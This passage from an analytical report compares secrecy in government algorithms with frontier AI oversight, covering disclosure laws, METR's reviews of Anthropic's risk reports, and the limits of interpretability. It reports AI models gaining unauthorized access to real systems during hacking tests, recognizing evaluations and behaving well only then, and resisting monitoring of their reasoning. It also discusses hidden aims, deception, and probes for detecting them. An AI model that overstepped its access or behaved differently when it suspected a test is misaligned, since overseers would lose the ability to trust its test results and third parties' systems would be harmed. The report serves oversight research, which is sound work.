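| Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A description of the tool, its data, its role in decisions and its risks | The public | Mandatory policy for central government |
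| The EU AI Act's right to explanation | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | EU law |

Idaho's law sets the strictest limits on secrecy. It applies to pretrial risk tools, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Nobody who builds or uses such a tool may claim a trade secret to keep the tool's records from a party in a criminal case. A defendant can therefore check her own score, which defendants assessed with COMPAS could not do. But the law covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have stopped Idaho from withholding its disability-budget formula. It also doesn't help defendants when a tool's builder never kept the records.

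Canada's directive, which took effect in 2019, does more to address missing records. A department must complete an impact assessment before using a system to make or support decisions about people, and then publish the results. It must also keep the right to inspect and test a vendor's software. But an assessment may still leave out information an applicant needs, as the one for visitor visas did.

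The European right to explanation covers people significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system. The optional explanation term in the European model clauses uses nearly the same words, so an agency that deletes it may later have to give a claimant an explanation that its vendor has no duty to help with. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so Arkansas's flowchart and Spain's BOSCO program would probably fall outside the right. Yet both are much easier to explain than a learned model. For fully automated decisions, the EU's data protection rules may fill that gap.

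Under the Act as passed, this right begins on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that public bodies mostly use. The proposal would also delay the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but not the article containing the right. With such a delay, the right would be in force, but an agency could argue to a claimant that no system yet falls under it.

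### Compliance

Governments have been slow to follow their own disclosure rules. Britain made its records compulsory for central government in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that it had published only 33 by January 2025. In 2024 a Canadian researcher, Joanna Redden, counted 303 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of those tools may not have needed an assessment because they did not help make decisions about people, so the difference between the two figures is an upper limit on the number of breaches. Canada has since published a register of about 400 AI systems.

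Most countries do not require disclosure of government AI systems. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, surveyed 135 countries and found that 18 percent, or about 24, had such a requirement, the lowest share for any policy they examined. But 58 percent had some general policy on AI transparency. Governments seem more willing to write transparency rules for others than for themselves, though some of the general policies are not binding.

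A disclosure requirement also does not mean that anyone complies with it. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI policies in 55 percent of cases. If that average held for disclosure rules, only about 13 countries would be carrying theirs out, but this estimate is rough because disclosure may be harder or easier than other policies. The survey ended in September 2025 and covered only national governments, so it leaves out cities such as Amsterdam and states such as Idaho.

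Officials gain little by publishing a record, and the British policy has no penalty for failing to publish one. A purchase contract could let a department hold back part of the price until the record is public, which would give the vendor a financial reason to help write it.

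## In overseeing frontier AI, which is the larger obstacle, company secrecy or the models' inscrutability?

Contract clauses and disclosure laws can make a vendor hand over what it knows, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, don't know some important things about their own systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on enormous amounts of data, and the result is a black box even to their own engineers. They also keep secret many facts they could easily disclose.

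Secrecy is the larger obstacle for the public, because companies have records of most of what outsiders cannot find out about frontier models. Inscrutability becomes the larger obstacle for evaluators once a company lets them in, because nobody can yet say with confidence what a model's goals are.

| What an overseer needs to know | What the company knows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What it used and where it came from | Secrecy |
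| Internal use | How staff use the models, including unreleased ones | Secrecy |
| Incidents | Those it has noticed | Secrecy, and records nobody has read |
| Test results | The full results, including unpublished ones | Secrecy about the results, inscrutability about what they mean |
| The model's aims | Indirect evidence from training and tests | Inscrutability |

Secrecy and inscrutability can both limit what overseers learn about the same subject, such as training data. A company that published all of this data could still not identify which documents had made the model flatter its users.

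### How much companies tell the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of secrecy. It gives 13 developers a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using the model. This is the latest edition, but the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are no longer the newest.

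IBM's score shows that a developer can answer nearly all of the index's questions, so the low scores reflect secrecy, not inscrutability. But IBM is unusual, as the other 12 companies average about 35. A company competing to build the most powerful model has more to lose than IBM by describing its methods, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

The drop from 58 probably exaggerates the change, since the researchers added new questions and new companies. Scores also depend on who prepared the report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI. A company that submits nothing gets no credit for facts the researchers could not find, which seems fair because the public could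 not easily find them either.

### What METR read and the public did not

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared public and private versions of Anthropic's safety evidence several times in 2026. The main case concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, including "Model 2", which existed only inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, points out that the previous report had rated the same risk "very low".

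Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

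The internal version contained examples that the public version left out. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of this secrecy, someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did, and could not have known that. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing gaps in monitoring could help people exploit them.

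### A speed-up of almost two

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find the problems in one model before the next arrives. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but it also stated that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

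METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was literally true, but 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

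By then METR had begun to study the question from inside Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

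According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the resulting study took more than eleven weeks and drew on about 15 staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

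The public cannot check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered and to list in general terms what they covered, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers know what sort of evidence is missing, which is more than Arkansas recipients knew about their formula, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence implies.

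Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the study. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which doesn't require understanding how the models work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position may be tempted to criticize less, even if its staff are honest.

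Redactions do not always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### Doubts that more access would not settle

If Anthropic had published every redacted passage, readers would have known as much about its monitoring as METR did, but they still would not have known whether the models had hidden aims, because METR didn't know either.

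Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument, and the people who wrote the list had all of the company's evidence. Its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they get bigger. A model might also behave badly only in particular situations that are harder to find than the company expects.

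Tests are weaker evidence of a model's safety if the model can recognize them. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 tasks in which it could do something harmful, and it never does. If the tasks resemble real work, she can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about one real task in 1,000. (With no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the tasks as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real work, and the limit rises to about one in 100.

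She needs the 90 percent figure to make that correction, but the company cannot give it to her because it does not know how often its model recognizes a test. Extra records would help somewhat, since a model sometimes writes that it may be in a test, but it may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Interpretability methods might eventually detect this recognition inside the model, but they cannot yet do so reliably.

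METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore depends heavily on what the models cannot do, as it did in an earlier review. METR (2026) agreed with the company's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that an outsider with access can correct in minutes.

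A model's limited ability is a good reason not to worry about it, but this reason weakens as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of research ability are already saturated, meaning that its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for its safety has to rest on its aims or on the controls around it. An overseer can inspect the controls if the company allows it, but permission alone will not enable her to determine the model's aims.

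Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary problems of measurement rather than from secrecy or inscrutability, and would remain even if everybody could read the models. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence about the research speed-up had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. For example, METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

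### Incidents the company had missed

An overseer may also fail to learn about an incident because the company has the record but has not read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it a real connection.

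Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Preparing the files made the company look at them, so METR's access was useful before METR had read anything.

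Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all, so the company had little choice but to use a model. The result therefore depends partly on the judgment of another black-box model. People can still test its accuracy by giving it transcripts of known incidents and rereading a sample of those it cleared.

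*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another late discovery, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model). The discovery worsened an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. A law requiring the company to report all it knew would not have revealed the gap during those eleven months, because Anthropic had not noticed it.

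### Disclosure duties and bills

Some disclosure duties are already law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation for regulators. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents.

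CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework, but the framework states what the company intends to do, and an overseer also needs to know the results.

The duties to report incidents are narrow. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the two state laws with an early federal draft, explains that the states' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Under such a definition, Anthropic probably had no duty to report any of Claude's four intrusions unless it caused harm of that kind, and the public learned of them because the company chose to publish them.

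Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
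| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. FAI, an American think tank, explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place.

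The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with secrecy. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent, and Anthropic was free to drop the check on computing power. Evaluators with a legal right to be there could presumably have finished that check. They would not need to publish everything they saw, so the company could still protect its methods from rivals.

They would have no better view of a model's aims than METR has, so a law on approving models has to settle who bears the burden of proof. Suppose neither the developer nor the regulator can tell whether a new model has harmful aims. If the developer must show that it is safe, the model stays unreleased, even though it may be harmless and useful. If the regulator must show that it is dangerous, the company may release it. More disclosure would not remove this choice, though better test evidence might make it less stark.

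### When secrecy protects the public

A company's secrets can also be dangerous to others. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had independently found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, replacing a faulty program would not fix them, and users have to move to different methods. The companies support the US government's call to speed up the switch to newer standards without these weaknesses.

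The companies told the government promptly. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The statement says there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Publishing the methods now would give attackers instructions before most organizations could switch. This is a much stronger argument for secrecy than Spain's government made about BOSCO, where officials feared that the code might contain an undiscovered flaw. Here the flaws are known and the systems are in use. The secrecy is also selective, since the government, which has to organize the response, knows what the companies found.

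Secrecy still has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government issued statements. A bank or hospital deciding which systems to replace first must rely on official advice without seeing the reason for it. The secrecy also may not last long. If two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third group could too, and Anthropic notes that non-American laboratories are also doing this research.

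The redactions in METR's study are harder to justify this way. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which protects its business and might also slow a dangerous race. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and both could apply as long as the company has competitors. The danger of publishing the cryptographic methods should mostly pass once organizations have replaced the weak systems, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages might still read them.

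## What does the record imply for interpretability as a safety remedy?

Nobody can yet establish what a frontier model's aims are, whatever documents its developer releases. Interpretability research might change this, but the history of government algorithms gives some reason to doubt how much safer it would make anyone. The doubt rests on this argument:

1. Arkansas's care-hours formula, Robodebt and Horizon harmed people for years, although people had written their rules and specialists could understand the evidence of their faults.
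2. The faults lasted mainly because agencies withheld that evidence and had reasons not to act on it.
3. A company that could read its models could still withhold what it found, and might still have reasons not to act.
4. Therefore, making models readable would not by itself make them safe.

Robodebt supports the first two premises best, because its rule was so simple, and Horizon supports them least. Any claim about what companies would do with readable models is a prediction, though Anthropic has already withheld evidence that METR thought important.

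The conclusion here is only that interpretability is insufficient as a safety remedy. Someone might go further and conclude that it is useless, or that it helps only when the people who get the results also have access to the system and the power to change it.

### Which conclusion follows?

The record clearly supports the claim that interpretability is not enough to make a system safe, since a single readable system that did lasting harm is a counterexample. Few researchers would object. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the assumption that understanding a model directly makes it safer "largely untested" and recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

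Interpretability can still be useful. Brant Fries could work through Ethel Jacobs's answers in court only because the Arkansas method was readable, and his calculation got her hours back. Readability helped a great deal in her case because by then her lawyer had access to the method and a judge had power over the state.

For interpretability to work as a safety remedy, the people who can read a system need both the power to stop it and a reason to act on the problems they find. Australia's Department of Human Services had full access to Robodebt, the power to stop it, and its own evidence that income averaging produced incorrect debts. The department continued the scheme because it wanted the savings.

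An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a group of benefits programs and a group of frontier models each have 100 serious faults. Investigators with access can establish 90 of the faults in the programs but only 10 of those in the models. In both groups, one finding in five reaches someone with the power to act, and that person acts half the time.

| | Faults established | Findings that reach someone with power | Faults corrected |
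|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits programs | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| Benefits programs, perfectly readable | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Frontier models | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Frontier models, better tools | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| Frontier models, better tools and four findings in five passed on | 60 | 48 | 24 |

Perfect readability corrects only one more fault in the benefits programs, because investigators could already establish most of them. In the frontier models, better tools correct six times as many faults but still leave 94 uncorrected. Passing on more findings without better tools would correct four. If frontier models are this much harder to investigate, anyone who judged interpretability by the benefits programs alone would underestimate it.

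### How a frontier model differs from a benefits formula

Anyone with a copy of the law can check whether benefits software follows it. If the law excludes a schoolchild's wages and the software counts them, the software is wrong. No statute sets out what a general-purpose model should do with every request, so a researcher may read its workings correctly and still not know whether she has found a fault. For example, she might find that a model represents the idea of deceiving someone, but the model needs that idea to write a detective story or recognize a fraudulent email.

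Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told readers of his essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that he thought it probably impossible, and not desirable, to make an AI that could not imitate a deceptive person. He wants to know whether a model is actively scheming against its operators. A reader offered an easy case, in which a model is writing a cake recipe but reasoning about complex bioengineering. Most cases will be less clear, so in this respect reading a model is less useful than reading a benefits formula.

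A frontier model may recognize a test and behave differently, which a benefits formula cannot do. Tests alone therefore reveal less about the model than about the formula, which makes interpretability more valuable for the model.

Anthropic met this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recounts that the model showed no misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests because it had recognized them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when interpretability researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved roughly 8 percent of the time. That figure applies to artificial test scenarios, not everyday use, and the intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways. But it showed that the perfect score was not good evidence of safety. Someone who saw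 only the model's answers could have suspected this but could not have shown it in this way.

In the welfare cases, there were also always records that someone could have examined. The early legal advice against Robodebt was on file, and a court or a journalist could in principle have obtained it. There may be no such document about a frontier model's hidden aims, even if the developer is willing to share everything it has. Disclosure can reveal only what somebody has recorded, so interpretability would first have to produce the evidence.

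*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes one way that machines could be easier to check than officials. Agencies make their experts document their decisions, but what the experts write may differ from what they did. Robodebt's Cabinet proposal, for example, promised no change to how income was assessed. Overseers cannot look inside an official's brain to check her account, but they could in theory compare an AI system's account with its internal reasoning. The article acknowledges that this would not replace existing forms of accountability. Inspecting a model also cannot explain why a manager chose to release it.

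### What researchers can read so far

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He observed that in ordinary software, such as a video game, a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, whereas nobody programs a language model's choice of words. He argued that developers therefore cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, and that the argument about deceptive AI remains unresolved because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

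The main technical difficulty Amodei described is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by mixing unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers use a method called a sparse autoencoder to look for combinations of neurons that each correspond to a single concept, or feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found at most about 3 percent of Sonnet's concepts.

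Researchers can also trace how features affect each other. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. Amodei hoped such work would eventually allow a "brain scan" that finds most of a model's problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he asked what use it would be to know every concept and circuit in a model, and admitted that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value.

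Nanda replied the following month. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda once believed this made interpretability a path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model is hiding nothing, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He asks whether one would have to understand 90 percent of a model to rule out deception, or 99.99 percent.

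One reader answered that a developer who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part. Another objected that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. Nanda doubts that any current method will be "highly reliable" for an AI far more intelligent than people, by which he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability in a portfolio of methods, because its mistakes may differ from those of other tests. He was least sure what would happen once many AI systems were doing the research themselves. That uncertainty matters more now that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic.

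Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar shift and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

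One reason is that people can now learn less from the reasoning that models write out before answering. Developers often monitor models by reading it, and in 2025 Nanda considered this an easier way to make progress than interpretability. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that companies urgently need tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

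Understanding a whole model may still be easier than it looks. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that networks mostly do not use superposition. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata judged that about 90 percent of neurons had one main function and only 2 to 4 percent were arbitrary mixtures. His claim is still a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron does would not explain how they act together. A benefits program with nine thousand clear rules is hard to follow for the same reason.

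### Would other methods do as well?

Some arguments that interpretability is useless do not rely on government algorithms. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field and points to its fast-growing number of success stories. A success story shows that a tool worked, but not that a simpler method would have failed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each tool with methods that do not look inside the model.

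Anthropic made such a comparison with its natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one moment and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the descriptions have to carry information about the state.

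Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that people had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and they could succeed even without the model's training data.

This is good evidence that interpretability is not useless, with two reservations. Training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be reconstructed, whether or not the descriptions are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm their findings by independent methods. A fault planted for an experiment may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Amodei describes an earlier exercise in which several teams found a planted fault, but only some used interpretability productively.

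### Seeing and holding to account

Other scholars had questioned the value of seeing inside a system well before these tools existed. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, set out ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Several of them apply directly to interpretability:

- Exposure may have no effect on an organization that can afford to ignore it. Ministers defended Robodebt for almost three years after newspapers had explained the fault.
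- A flood of material can hide what matters, by accident or on purpose. A regulator who received a list of 30 million features would need help to find the ten that concerned deception.
- A description of a system covers one moment, and the system may then change. Nanda told a reader that modest further training should not make interpretability results obsolete, and that developers could rerun their tools after larger changes. Somebody would have to make sure they did.

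Ananny and Crawford propose examining the whole arrangement of people, code and institutions, not only the code. The Arkansas case supports this, since only some of its faults were in the code. But Ananny and Crawford are writing about accountability. An engineer who examines her model's internals to find out why it cheats on a task does not need to hold anyone to account, and the limits they describe give her little reason to stop.

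### Who runs the tools, sees the results and acts

The tools need a model's internal numbers, so mostly the company's own staff run them on closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and working versions for popular open models, but an outsider cannot apply them to Claude without Anthropic's permission. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), which argues for basing audits and certification on interpretability, concedes that expertise may stay concentrated in rich organizations and that inspection could expose companies' proprietary internals. Companies could therefore refuse inspection on trade-secret grounds, as vendors of government software have. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", in which a company satisfies an auditor with explanations that do not reflect how its model works.

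Outsiders may see a company's interpretability results only as the company describes them. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of Anthropic's evidence on misalignment relatively lightweight, and they had less access than Anthropic later promised its evaluators. They could judge what Anthropic reported about its models, but a review on those terms does not let anyone rerun the tools to check the results.

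Knowing about a fault has already proved insufficient at Anthropic. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the intrusions by Claude models during tests of their hacking ability and unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The company blamed poor operational security and two tendencies of its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models.

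This case differs from Robodebt because Anthropic published what it knew and may not have known how to fix the problem. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so correcting a fault in one setting may leave it in others. But the company could have controlled internet access more tightly without understanding the models any better, and it improved its containment and monitoring only after the incidents.

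People who have to act on a tool's warning will also need to be convinced that it is right. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, simple programs that look for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. Suppose a probe catches 99 percent of deliberate deception and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest work. A company runs it on a million tasks, of which 100 involve deception. The probe flags 99 of those and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. It has still cut the search from a million transcripts to about 10,000, which one person could skim in 168 hours at one a minute. The probe is therefore valuable for screening, but a manager who receives a single alarm can reasonably doubt it.

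A manager with a product to launch has a motive to doubt an unwelcome interpretability result. The state's lawyer in Arkansas conceded after Fries's calculation because both sides accepted him as an authority on the method. Interpretability has no similarly settled procedure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that interpretability methods use incompatible measures of success. A reluctant company can therefore dismiss a result without saying anything false. In reply to Nanda, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI doubted that internal evidence alone would persuade other people that a model was deceptive.

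Evidence about behaviour would help, for example if a model flagged by a probe then misbehaved in a scenario it didn't recognize as a test. An audience able to judge that evidence would also help. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without critical observers, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* would judge tools for public policy by whether regulators and safety teams can use them, rather than by how much a few specialists learn.

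In 2025 Amodei opposed laws requiring companies to scan their models, because the methods were so immature that nobody knew what to require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. Outsiders would then know which tools a company had tried, but the company could comply fully and still release a model that its own tools had flagged. It could prevent this by writing down before the tests which result would delay the release, and by giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch. If it waits until a probe flags a problem, the launch date will already be set when people argue over whether to trust the probe.
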